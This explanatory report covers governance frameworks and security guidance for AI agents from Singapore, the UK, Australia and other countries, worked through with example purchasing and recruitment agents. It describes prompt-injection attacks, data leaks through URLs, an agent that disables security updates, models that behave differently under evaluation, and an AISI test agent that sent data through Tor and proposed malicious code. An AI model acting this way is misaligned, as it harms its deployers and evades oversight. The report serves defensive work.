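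Checkpoints matter even more for the agent that ranks job applicants. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. It also trains recruiters to recognise cases its agents handle badly, such as unusual career paths. A recruiter with that training would be more likely to notice that the agent had ranked parents returning to work at the bottom of the list.

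An approval system can also fail, most obviously when nobody answers. IMDA advises denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable, or when the agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. If the purchasing agent tries to buy a EUR 450 printer at 2 a.m. and nobody responds, the order should wait. Treating an hour's silence as consent would remove the checkpoint when the company has least oversight. The agent can still resubmit a denied order, so the company also needs a limit on retries.

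### Override rate and response time

Version 1.5 of the framework added two indicators of weak oversight. The override rate is how often people reject or modify what the agent proposes. A low rate may mean that they are approving everything automatically. Response time is how long they take to review an action, and a short time may indicate automation bias or fatigue.

Suppose a manager receives 60 requests from the purchasing agent in a month and changes one of them, an override rate of 1.7%. That could mean the manager isn't reading the requests, or that the agent is choosing stationery well. If the manager also spent a median of three seconds on each request, including those with a new supplier's quote attached, inattention is the more likely explanation.

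IMDA sets no target for either figure, and a universal target would make little sense, because a reviewer needs longer to assess a job applicant than an order for envelopes. The company can instead look for changes over time and for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues', which the framework also recommends. Neither indicator measures how many mistakes reviewers miss. Both are also easy to distort. For example, a manager who knows that reviews are timed can leave a request open for a while before approving it.

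### Testing before launch

IMDA recommends testing an agent's whole workflow as well as its final output, because an agent can reach the right result through steps it shouldn't have taken. Tests should show whether the agent completes the task, follows the company's procedures, asks for approval when it should, and calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. The company should also repeat the tests, because the same agent may behave differently on the same input.

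One test of the purchasing agent might offer it a EUR 510 chair when its limit is EUR 500. A single refusal proves little, so the company might repeat the test 50 times with different wording. It should also send a EUR 510 order directly to the payment system. If the system accepts the order, the limit exists only in the agent's instructions, and nothing will stop an order over the limit when the agent fails to follow them.

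Google and three Singapore government agencies tested computer use agents on possible public-sector tasks. In one, the agent helped citizens apply for social assistance and was supposed to leave out irrelevant personal details, but it included them in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it treated everything it had received as required. In another, testers gave a chatbot malicious instructions, and the agent talking to it sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. A supplier's web page could redirect the purchasing agent in the same way, which is another reason for a list of permitted sites.

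### Rolling out in stages

Testing won't reveal everything, so IMDA suggests introducing an agent gradually. A company can at first restrict who uses the agent, which tools it has or which systems it can reach.

GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, restricted all three when it introduced coding agents in October 2025. Only its own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. During this first phase, GovTech built central logging and a controlled way to make these connections. The second phase, which was beginning when IMDA published the case study, extends the agents to developers in other agencies and then to contractors.

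The purchasing agent might start with two trained employees, one supplier and a limit of EUR 100 per order. The framework does not specify how long a phase should last or what an agent must achieve before the next one. It would be sensible to decide this in advance, for example 200 orders with no more than two errors, because a manager who is pleased with the agent will be tempted to start the next phase early.

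IMDA also recommends defining what triggers a later review, such as a new model, a modified tool or worse performance, and matching the review to the risk. Rewording a prompt may need only a light check, while replacing the model or giving the agent more autonomy may need a full one. Under this approach, the company could not raise the limit from EUR 500 to EUR 5,000 just by editing a setting.

### Monitoring, halting and terminating

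Agents can produce more log entries than anyone can read, so the company has to decide in advance what should raise an alert. IMDA's examples are attempts at unauthorised access and too many repeated tool calls within a set time. Other software, including another agent, can also look for unusual behaviour. The company should make sure nobody can delete the record of a failure.

Each type of alert then needs its own response. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. For catastrophic malfunction or compromise, IMDA advises considering termination and a fallback. The purchasing agent's settings might be:

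- A second order for the same item within a week goes on a list for the Monday review.
- Thirty identical tool calls in five minutes halt the agent until an employee restarts it.
- Any attempt to change a supplier's bank details ends the run and cancels the agent's credentials.

When an agent orders office supplies, the fallback is a person who can place the orders. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over their work, and may then be unable to do the job when the agent is unavailable. If no one else can place the orders, the company may hesitate to stop the agent, which makes its stop control weaker than it appears. The risk is greater for payroll or recruitment, where a week's delay does more harm.

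### Budget limits appear mainly in the examples

The main text of the framework does not recommend a cap on an agent's total spending, steps or running time. Its closest equivalents are rate limits, which prevent excessive tool use, and approval thresholds for payments. An approval threshold, like the purchasing agent's cap on single orders, does not limit total spending.

The case studies describe firmer limits. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each cycle, the HR director issues a digital credential that states which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims, and a ceiling for the combined bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. For example, with base salaries of EUR 400,000 and a 5% margin, the agent could transfer at most EUR 420,000. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential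 and blocks anything outside it, whatever the agent has concluded or an attacker has told it.

This is the framework's best example of a budget limit because a named person sets the figure, it covers the total, it expires after one cycle, and the agent cannot change it. The ceiling would stop a transfer with an extra zero, but the company needs other checks to stop the agent from paying the right total to the wrong people.

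Cyber Sierra, a Singapore compliance company, limits how many times its agent can try to answer a question on a security questionnaire. Another AI model and automatic metrics assess each answer, and the system stops if the answer does not pass both checks within three tries. Ant International, a payments company, similarly ends a workflow after a specific number of failed tries, though IMDA does not give the number.

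| Limit on | Main text | Case studies |
|---|---|---|
| Single payments | Approval above a set amount | Terminal 3's limits on expense claims |
| Total spending | None | Terminal 3's ceiling on the payroll transfer |
| Failed attempts | Alerts for repeated tool calls | Three iterations at Cyber Sierra; a set number at Ant International |
| Computation | Rate limits on tool use | None |
| Running time | Authority that expires, but no limit on the run | None |

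A company without a spending ceiling has not departed from any recommendation in the main text, because the case studies only illustrate what others have done, though it may still have been careless. Both ideas could apply to the purchasing agent. A manager could declare its spending cap at the start of each month, and the agent could give up on an order after three refusals. How the company enforces these limits depends on the software that runs the agent.

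### Voluntary guidance and existing law

The framework is voluntary. Techgoondu's *Singapore debuts agentic AI governance framework to manage growing risks* (2026) reports that Singapore has mainly relied on existing laws, such as those on personal data, to manage AI risks. Organisations therefore remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. Financial firms also have the Monetary Authority of Singapore's guidelines to consider.

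At the launch, Teo said it was "too early" to decide how to assign liability for the agent itself, according to The Business Times' *Singapore unveils new framework to rein in risks of autonomous AI agents*. Teo added that consumer protection laws apply however a company provides its service.

IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from May, covers liability in more detail. It summarises the views of a working group of more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Technologically neutral laws still apply to people who act through agents, and most of the group thought that contract law and negligence could deal with many of the remaining cases. People outside a contract generally cannot rely on it, so to recover a loss they would usually have to show that someone owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a loss that was not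 too remote.

That can be hard to prove against a chain of companies that each hold their own records. The group also found no settled answer for cases in which everyone had the relevant safeguards in place and the agent still caused harm in an unforeseeable way. It considered strict liability, which would spare victims from having to prove fault but could also expose companies to liability without clear bounds and give others less reason to be careful. The paper makes no specific policy recommendations.

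The framework could still matter in a negligence case. A court deciding whether a deployer took reasonable care might well look at what official guidance recommended at the time. Suppose the purchasing agent sends a small supplier's website so many requests that the site goes down for a day. IMDA names this kind of disruption as a risk and rate limits as a control. A company that had set no rate limit would have trouble arguing that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

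Latham & Watkins' *Singapore AI Guidance* (2026) lists three significant Singapore texts on AI from May and June 2026, the third of which was published by the Personal Data Protection Commission. Data protection law is binding, unlike the framework, so a company whose agent handles personal data should also read the commission's text.

### The cyber security addendum

IMDA leaves much of the security detail to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA). According to CSA's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the agency consulted on an addendum about agents from 22 October to 31 December 2025 and published it on 17 June 2026. Version 1.5 of the framework came out 12 days earlier and still links to the draft, so a company that follows the link may read the draft instead of the final addendum.

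The addendum supplements CSA's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, and companies should read the two together. It helps system owners map an agent's workflow, find where an attacker could interfere, and choose controls for each stage of development. CSA works through examples with different levels of autonomy, including coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection. The examples don't include a purchasing agent, but client onboarding is a useful comparison because it also involves documents from outsiders.

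For the mapping, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through a system to see what it can influence. For the purchasing agent, the trace might start with a product description on a supplier's page. The agent reads the description, stores a summary in its memory and uses that summary a week later to fill in an order. An instruction hidden in the description could therefore change the delivery address on that order, and checking web pages only on the day of the order would miss it. The company could prevent this by having the order form take the address from the company's records and not letting the agent edit it.

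## Applying the security agencies' advice on agents

NIST's control overlays for agents are still only planned, but the security agencies of five countries have published advice on containing an agent that malfunctions or that an attacker takes over. The agencies are more cautious than Singapore about using agents. A company can lawfully ignore their advice, but it may have to explain why after an incident.

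### Who wrote the advice

Six agencies wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the US agencies CISA and NSA, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The NSA announced it on 30 April 2026. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026) dates it to 1 May, probably because of the time difference with Australia. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is a separate edition of the same guidance, issued on 21 July, so companies need not treat it as new recommendations.

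The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) added its own interim advice on 20 August, mainly for organisations that build environments for highly autonomous agents. A company that buys its agent can turn most of the advice into questions for the vendor.

ASD has also published advice on harnesses, the software around the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses' impact* dates one update to 13 July. That update describes the harness as handling planning, tool use, output checks and the coordination of several agents. ASD has since released guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. ASD's *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) contains specific controls for agents, most of which a deployer would apply through the harness.

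### Tasks the agencies would keep from agents

The joint guidance tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. It also suggests considering other solutions, including dropping a low-value process. A company that needs the same paper every month might do better with a standing order than with an agent.

The purchasing agent probably passes this test as long as its orders are small and it handles little personal data. The ranking agent almost certainly fails, because it processes 3,000 CVs and its mistakes can keep people from getting jobs. The EU AI Act lets the company use the ranking agent if the company meets the duties for high-risk systems, whereas the six agencies advise against using it. Singapore's framework is also more permissive than the agencies' advice. One of its case studies is an agent that runs a monthly payroll.

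The joint guidance is not entirely consistent about whether agents should be limited to low-risk tasks. The introduction says "only" low-risk tasks, but the conclusion advises "beginning with" them, which implies that an organisation may go further later. The agencies also recommend keeping high-risk agents in separate domains, which implies that some organisations will have them. A reasonable reading is that a company should stay with low-risk tasks until it has evidence that its controls work. Even then, ranking job applicants would be a poor first higher-risk project.

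### Why the model's own safeguards are not enough

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that block dangerous behaviour. The NCSC regards these safeguards as a baseline. It advises against relying on them alone because attackers may bypass them and they may be too weak for riskier uses.

The main problem is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a supplier's web page. The model receives the company's instructions and the supplier's text together and cannot reliably tell which to obey. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares this to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that an attacker tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix a conventional confused deputy, but the paper calls language models "inherently confusable", so an organisation can only reduce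 the risk and limit the damage. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a model. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that ASD agrees and urges controls in the harness.

Agents can also misbehave without an attacker. The joint guidance describes an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. Models may also behave differently during evaluation, which makes good test results less reassuring. On long tasks, the software may lose a restriction when it compresses the agent's earlier instructions to save space. The NCSC therefore suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

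In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing a model with its built-in filters disabled when the institute's monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic. The agent had proposed a malicious code change to a real open-source project. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports 19 instances, across 10 test runs, of agents taking actions that involved real people or organisations. The attack on the project failed, and researchers found no resulting harm. The incident shows that network monitoring can catch behaviour that a model's training did not prevent. It does not show that the filters would have failed, since they were off.

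### Choosing how much autonomy to allow

The NCSC advises organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs before they choose controls. It distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, where people approve actions before they happen; human-on-the-loop systems, where people monitor the agent and can intervene; and human-out-of-the-loop systems, which run without human review.

One agent can combine all three. The purchasing agent might need approval for orders above EUR 200, place smaller ones while an employee watches the order list, and compare prices overnight with nobody watching.

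Watching an agent only works if the person can keep up with it. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC warns problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions. The company could hold every small order for ten minutes before sending it, so the employee has time to cancel.

Under the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. High-impact actions always need it, and the agencies recommend checkpoints wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as before deleting critical records. ASD tightened its own control on this in September. It had recommended that AI applications flag actions the organisation defined as risky, and now recommends requiring approval before any sensitive or high-impact action.

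The six agencies also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions and adding a person's approval for high-stakes ones. Joint approval by agents may offer less protection than it appears to, because agents that run on the same model can make the same mistake, and the guidance warns that one agent's false output can spread to others. A second agent can catch obvious errors, but the company should not count it as an independent reviewer.

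Like IMDA, the NCSC suggests a gradual rollout, starting with experiments during office hours and extending to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

### Isolating the agent

The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls which files, networks and services they can reach. It ranks network access on four levels, which *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) sets out. The last column applies them to the company's two agents.

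| Level | What the agent can reach | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | Neither agent |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | Purchasing agent, with five suppliers' websites |
| 3 | Only the AI model's own service | Ranking agent on a hosted model |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model inside the sandbox | Ranking agent on a local model |

The recommended default is to deny every connection and allow only those the task requires. If a fixed list of allowed connections is too rigid, a proxy (software that relays the agent's traffic) can hold any other connection until a person approves it.

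Heaton points out that even an agent that can only read may leak data. A hidden instruction can make it add private information to the next web address it visits, which sends the information to that site's owner. A list of approved sites blocks most of these leaks, but not those to sites on the list. The company should therefore be wary of approving any site where outsiders can post content or collect data.

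The NCSC has a similar scale for computing, from sharing a machine with other work to running on dedicated hardware. An agent that buys toner is unlikely to need its own server. But because agents may find weaknesses in a sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each layer still works.

### Identity, credentials and tools

Like NIST and IMDA, all three sets of advice call for each agent to have its own identity. ASD also recommends a register of each agent's identifier, owner, business purpose, accounts, credentials, tools, permissions and the data it can access. The joint guidance recommends that systems refuse any agent missing from the register, and that the organisation periodically compare the register with the agents actually running.

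Credentials should expire when the job is done. The NCSC adds that a proxy can insert a password or key into the agent's request without exposing it to the agent, so the agent cannot leak it.

Permissions also need checking each time an agent uses them. The joint guidance describes a customer support agent that received broad access when it started up. An attacker compromises the agent's scheduling component, and the agent uses its old authorisation to reach sensitive account functions. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. A fresh check before each request could have blocked the access to account functions.

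In another scenario from the guidance, an employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. One of ASD's September controls would prevent this by limiting each tool call to what both the user and the agent are permitted to do. The employee could not delete the logs directly, so the agent could not delete them for the employee. The six agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete them.

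ASD recommends giving an agent only the tools its purpose requires. The joint guidance also recommends keeping an approved list of tools and versions. It says tool descriptions should use neutral language, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

ASD's control on outside content is the most useful one against prompt injection. ASD recommends treating anything the agent retrieves as untrusted, even after filtering, and preventing that content from changing the agent's instructions, permissions or approval requirements. For example, if a supplier's page claims that promotional orders need no approval, the model may treat the claim as true, but the harness should still require a manager's approval. The control would not stop the same page from leading the agent to pick a more expensive chair for EUR 490, because that purchase is within its permissions.

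Employees can undo much of this by connecting an agent to their work accounts themselves. ASD recommends letting only administrators approve outside applications that connect through OAuth, a common standard for granting access without sharing a password. It also recommends reviewing those approvals at least every six months.

### Halting an agent

The NCSC says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, because the agent may have started others that keep working. The NCSC therefore recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the connection to the model.

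A stop control also needs someone to use it. The NCSC wants a named person or group to be responsible for the agent's activity, with real-time monitoring for higher-risk uses. ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November, recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. It covers only test environments, but a company could do the same with a live agent. For example, it could, without warning, ask the employee on duty to halt the purchasing agent, then time the response and check whether any orders went out afterwards. Stopping the agent does not cancel orders it has already placed, so the employee also needs the suppliers' phone numbers.

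### Scope, budget and stopping compared

| Limit | Joint guidance | NCSC interim advice | ASD's September controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Low-risk tasks, least privilege, approved tools | Documented "red lines", sandbox, only necessary connections | Minimum tools and permissions |
| Money | None | None reported | None |
| Computation and running time | Rate limits that interrupt long tasks, with no figure | Early experiments in office hours | None |
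| Stopping condition | Stop and ask a person when uncertain | Instructions state when to stop and seek approval | None, though high-impact actions wait for approval |
| Stop control | Live monitoring and interruption | Immediate halt, including network and model access | None |

The agencies give far more detail on scope than on budgets. The joint guidance recommends limiting an agent's use of resources, partly because an attacker can flood the agent with work until the system runs out of capacity. But like NIST's controls, the guidance treats resource use as a security problem, so it does not cover money that an agent wastes while acting within its permissions.

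None of the texts is known to set a numerical limit on an agent's rate, running time or spending. ASD does set figures where it has a settled view. The same September update recommends penetration tests at least every six months and limits some encrypted network sessions to less than four hours. The agencies could have advised each deployer to set its own spending cap, even though a single cap for every agent would make little sense.

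### What the advice is worth without a penalty

The joint guidance carries a disclaimer that it is general material, not legal advice. The agencies accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it. ASD also words its September controls as recommendations. The advice matters more when a regulator, customer or court judges whether a company's security was good enough.

The guidance is intended partly for critical infrastructure operators, many of which already have binding security duties. The EU's NIS2 Directive, for example, requires energy companies, hospitals and many other organisations to take appropriate and proportionate security measures, taking the state of the art into account. No EU country's agency helped write the joint guidance, and the directive does not require anyone to follow it. But an authority assessing an operator's AI agent would have few other official texts on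 agents to consult.

The law may become stricter. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in May 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). In Australia, an OpenAI incident that affected Services Australia, a government agency, led to PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which examines reporting duties and regulation.

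ASD's numbered controls are easier to use in audits and contracts than the joint guidance. An auditor can ask to see the agent register and check that every agent has an owner, but would struggle to test whether a task is "low-risk". A customer can make a control binding by naming it in a contract, as with NIST's outcomes. Tech Jacks Solutions says that advice from these agencies has often become a baseline expectation in regulated industries and US federal procurement. This is a commentator's generalisation, so suppliers should still check what their own customers require.

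It is uncertain whether courts will use the advice. As with Singapore's framework, a court hearing a negligence case could treat it as evidence of what harm the company should have foreseen and which precautions were reasonable, but the advice would not settle either point.

Suppose a hidden instruction on a web page makes the purchasing agent send employees' home addresses to a fraudster. The agencies had warned of such attacks, and the NCSC had recommended blocking unapproved destinations. A company that let its agent visit any website would have a weak defence, especially as a list of approved sites would have cost little and stopped the transfer. The advice would help a claimant much less in a dispute over whether a limit of 100 steps was too high, because the agencies give no figure to compare it with.

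A company that followed the advice can say so in its defence, but it needs evidence, such as the register, the logs and the results of shutdown tests. A court could still decide that the circumstances required more.

The ranking agent is harder to defend. If the 3,000 CVs leaked, a claimant's lawyer could quote the agencies' recommendation to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The company could reply that the AI Act permits such agents and that it had isolated this one from the internet. The recommendation would carry less weight in a discrimination claim, since the agencies were writing about cyber security. A company that goes ahead should record before launch why it departed from the advice, what controls it added and who decided, because an explanation written after a leak will be much less convincing.

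## Meeting the expectations of financial, consumer and other regulators

Unlike the security agencies, which can only advise, financial and consumer regulators can penalise a company for what its agent did. They do not need a law on AI to do so, because existing law already governs how companies treat customers, handle their money and use their data, whether an employee or an agent does the work.

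Guidance from these regulators explains how they interpret existing legal duties. If an insurer's AI agent tells a customer that a policy covers flooding when it does not, the insurer has misled the customer and broken the law, whether or not any guidance on agents exists. An insurer that treats its customers properly does not break the law by ignoring the guidance, but ignoring it would be unwise because it shows what the regulator will look for.

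### When an agent needs authorisation

The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 makes it a criminal offence to carry on a regulated financial activity without authorisation or an exemption. Albu reports that the FCA says authorisation may be needed when an agent's activities include payment services, financial promotions, some information services, credit broking or financial advice. A company cannot avoid the requirement by calling itself a technology provider. Parliament decides which activities need authorisation, so the FCA cannot change the rule for a promising product.

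An agent can move gradually into regulated activity. One that explains how mortgages work probably needs no authorisation. If it recommends a particular mortgage to a particular customer, it may be giving regulated advice, and if it then submits the application, it may also be arranging the loan. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company may have to repeat its assessment as it adds functions to a product. The FCA accepts that these questions can be complex, especially where a language model relies on personal context. An agent that remembers a customer's salary and debts can easily turn a general answer into a personal recommendation.

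A scope limit therefore has legal value here, as it does under the EU AI Act. A company that wants to stay outside financial regulation can withhold the tools for applying, paying and investing. The agent can still give advice in conversation, so the company also has to test what the agent tells people. The FCA expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of financial information and advice from their models, and to back those disclaimers with operational safeguards.

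The purchasing agent almost certainly needs no authorisation, because it spends the company's own money on the company's own supplies. It might need authorisation if the company sold the agent to other businesses and let it start payments from their bank accounts.

Any such assessment may soon be out of date. In January 2026 the FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail financial services, which made seven recommendations. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the regulatory boundary within three to six months of the report.

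### The Consumer Duty and senior managers

Authorised firms that serve retail customers must follow the FCA's Consumer Duty rules. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and support them in pursuing their financial objectives. The rules do not mention agents, but they apply whether the firm built its agent or bought it.

Suppose a bank plans to offer an agent that moves spare money into a savings account every Friday, and tests show that it sometimes moves the rent money too. The harm is now foreseeable, so if the bank launches the agent without a safeguard, it will struggle to show that it met the Duty. It could set the agent's payment system to leave at least £1,000 in the current account, or ask the customer to approve each transfer. The Duty doesn't prescribe either, so the bank has to choose a measure that works, check how customers fare and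 put things right when they lose out.

The FCA also expects firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have, what risks they create and which controls those risks require, both in real time and under stress. Judging by Albu's account, this is the closest the FCA's statement comes to requiring a stop control. A firm could hardly claim real-time control over an agent it had no means of halting, but the firm decides how the halt works and how quickly it takes effect.

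Under the senior managers regime, the FCA can also take action against a senior manager personally if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager who does not know how much the agent may spend, or does not know who can stop it at night, would find it hard to show reasonable steps. The Mills Review left this regime and the Consumer Duty unchanged. A&O Shearman expects the FCA to clarify how they apply to autonomous AI. This would help because it is not yet clear how closely a manager has to monitor an agent that takes thousands of actions a day.

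### Customers who send their own agents

A bank may also receive instructions from a customer's agent. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on.

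That wording seems to let a bank refuse. But the law firm Freshfields (2026) asks whether the Consumer Duty might effectively require institutions to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them. The FCA's later statement makes this less likely, because it asks firms to consider whether to accept such payments, and there would be little point in asking if they had to. A bank that refuses should still have a defensible reason, such as being unable to verify what the customer authorised.

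The FCA has published separate guidance for consumers. Business Quarter reports that the guidance describes several ways to give an agent authority, including approving each transaction or letting the agent act within predetermined limits. The first is an approval checkpoint, and the second is a budget limit if the limits include an amount of money. The guidance does not require firms to offer either.

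The FCA has gone somewhat further in what it tells firms. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator outlined good and poor practice and said agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published in October and updated on 1 December, draws its examples from supervisory work, talks with industry and the regulator's own AI testing schemes. These examples are not rules, but a supervisor can still ask a firm why its agent resembles an example of poor practice, and the firm should have an answer. A firm that based its policy on the October version should read the December one.

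More specific rules may follow, but the FCA's plans so far are not binding. In March it said it would consider "whether change or development of regulation is needed to support agentic AI payments" (Payment Expert, 2026). It is doing this with the Treasury as part of a wider overhaul of payment regulation (Linklaters, *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins*). By October it was planning a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). It also intends to bring firms, technology providers and policymakers together in an "Agentic Policy Sprint".

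### Consumer law for every other business

Consumer protection law applies to nearly all companies that sell to the public, not only financial firms. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that a business is responsible for what its agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. A business that breaks the law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

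The CMA's guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). The binding rules are in statutes such as the Consumer Rights Act 2015 and the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The CMA applies these rules to four kinds of agent, including one that processes refunds. Suppose a shop gives online customers 60 days to return goods, although the law requires only 14 days for a change of mind. An agent that refuses a return on day 30 follows the statute but breaks the shop's own terms. The CMA wants somebody with appropriate experience to regularly review such exchanges for this kind of error.

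The CMA calls this having a "human in the loop", although the review comes after the agent's decision, whereas the National Cyber Security Centre uses the term for review before the decision. A company that has to satisfy both should describe what its reviewer does instead of using the term.

When an agent goes wrong, the CMA advises acting quickly, "for example by refining prompts or workflows". This advice could be stronger. If the refund agent has refused 400 valid claims, a new prompt might not fix the problem, and the agent will keep deciding claims in the meantime. It is safer to halt the agent, have staff handle refunds, and restart it once tests show that the correction works. The CMA does not require this, but a company that left a faulty agent running would be responsible for each further refusal.

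Limiting an agent's scope can itself mislead customers. In another of the CMA's examples, a company offers an agent that finds the cheapest deals. The company may limit the agent to five suppliers, but it must disclose how much of the market the agent looked at. Otherwise, a customer may assume that the cheapest of the five offers is the cheapest available.

The CMA went further on approval in a separate policy paper, using the example of an agent that negotiates, switches providers and buys things for a consumer. According to Ashurst, the safeguards the CMA identifies include accepting liability for the agent's actions, training it to disclose important information and ensuring that it gets mandatory confirmation. A confirmation step would make a good approval checkpoint, but the CMA offers it as a safeguard in an example, and the statutes do not require one before every purchase.

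### Personal agents and the launch of Muse

The first large public test of this approach came in late 2026, when technology companies prepared to offer personal agents to UK consumers. The DRCF's October statement on these agents outlined how the forum's four members would work together. Any fines would come from the members, because the forum has no power to impose them.

On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers setting out what its four regulators expect of firms bringing such agents to market. The regulators complained that "engagement has not been consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026). In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore approves of the letter but points out that the government has published nothing similar on agents that use public services for citizens. A company whose agent applies for a benefit or files a tax return for someone therefore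 has much less guidance than one whose agent makes retail purchases.

On 24 November, the day Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the UK, the CMA (2026) said in a statement that suppliers must make sure consumers can easily control what an agent can access and how much autonomy it has. Consumers also need to know how their choices will affect the agent's actions. The agent must work as marketed, and its terms must not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

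The CMA derives its requirement for an autonomy setting from businesses' general duties to treat people fairly and not mislead them. No UK statute gives consumers a right to such a setting, and a court could disagree with the CMA. But few companies will want to risk a tenth of their turnover by challenging the requirement.

The case also shows that a regulator can get a company to change a product without fining it. Meta had told the CMA of its plans some weeks earlier, and after they talked, Meta changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. The CMA has not said which terms changed or by how much, and it is still talking to Meta, so it is too early to call this a success for consumers.

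The CMA and the Information Commission, the data protection regulator, jointly tell users to find the settings that control when an agent needs their approval, and remind them that they can start with the most limited mode. They also suggest checking whether a permission covers one task or continues indefinitely. This is good advice for companies too. A supplier that made the most limited mode the default would protect the many people who never open the settings.

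### Data protection

The GDPR and its UK counterpart are the closest thing these regulators enforce to a binding limit on an agent's scope. A company may collect personal data only for specified purposes and may use only what is necessary for them. If the ranking agent needs only CVs, the company has no basis for letting it read employees' medical records, even if its permissions allow it. Data protection regulators can also order a company to stop processing data, which in effect lets them switch an agent off.

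Under these rules, the company that determines why and how an agent uses the data is the controller and usually has primary liability, while a vendor that only follows the controller's instructions is a processor. Freshfields warns that a processor acting outside its authority may become a controller. For example, a vendor that used the 3,000 CVs to train its own models without permission would probably be directly liable for that use. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent exceeds its instructions and neither company wanted it to, so the contract between them should cover that case.

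Regulators have started to apply these rules specifically to agents. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), issued on 4 December, discloses talks with several global technology companies about agents and related model training. The DPC is the lead GDPR regulator for many of the largest platforms because their European headquarters are in Ireland, so the outcome of these talks could affect products across the EU.

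### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has written final guidelines specifically on AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* records that MAS issued them on 7 October 2026 and that the requirements on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. The guidelines cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI, expressly including AI agents.

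Many summaries still describe the draft guidelines, so a bank preparing for October 2027 should work from the final text. MAS consulted on the draft from 13 November 2025 to 31 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025). The draft set out supervisory expectations on oversight, risk management systems and policies, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the staff and capacity a firm needs.

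MAS guidelines have slightly less force than the word "requirements" suggests. Ignoring one is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but MAS considers a firm's compliance when assessing its risk. A bank will take that more seriously than a shop takes IMDA's voluntary framework, because MAS supervises the bank every year and can make it harder for the bank to operate.

MAS has also worked with banks and fintech companies on controls for agents while they run. Their white paper of 3 July 2026, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, proposes a framework for agents to carry out financial tasks safely, securely and reliably, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026). Because it focuses on running agents, it is probably more relevant to budgets and stopping than general guidelines are. But it is an industry proposal,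 and a bank can take a different approach without departing from the guidelines.

### What binds on scope, spending and stopping

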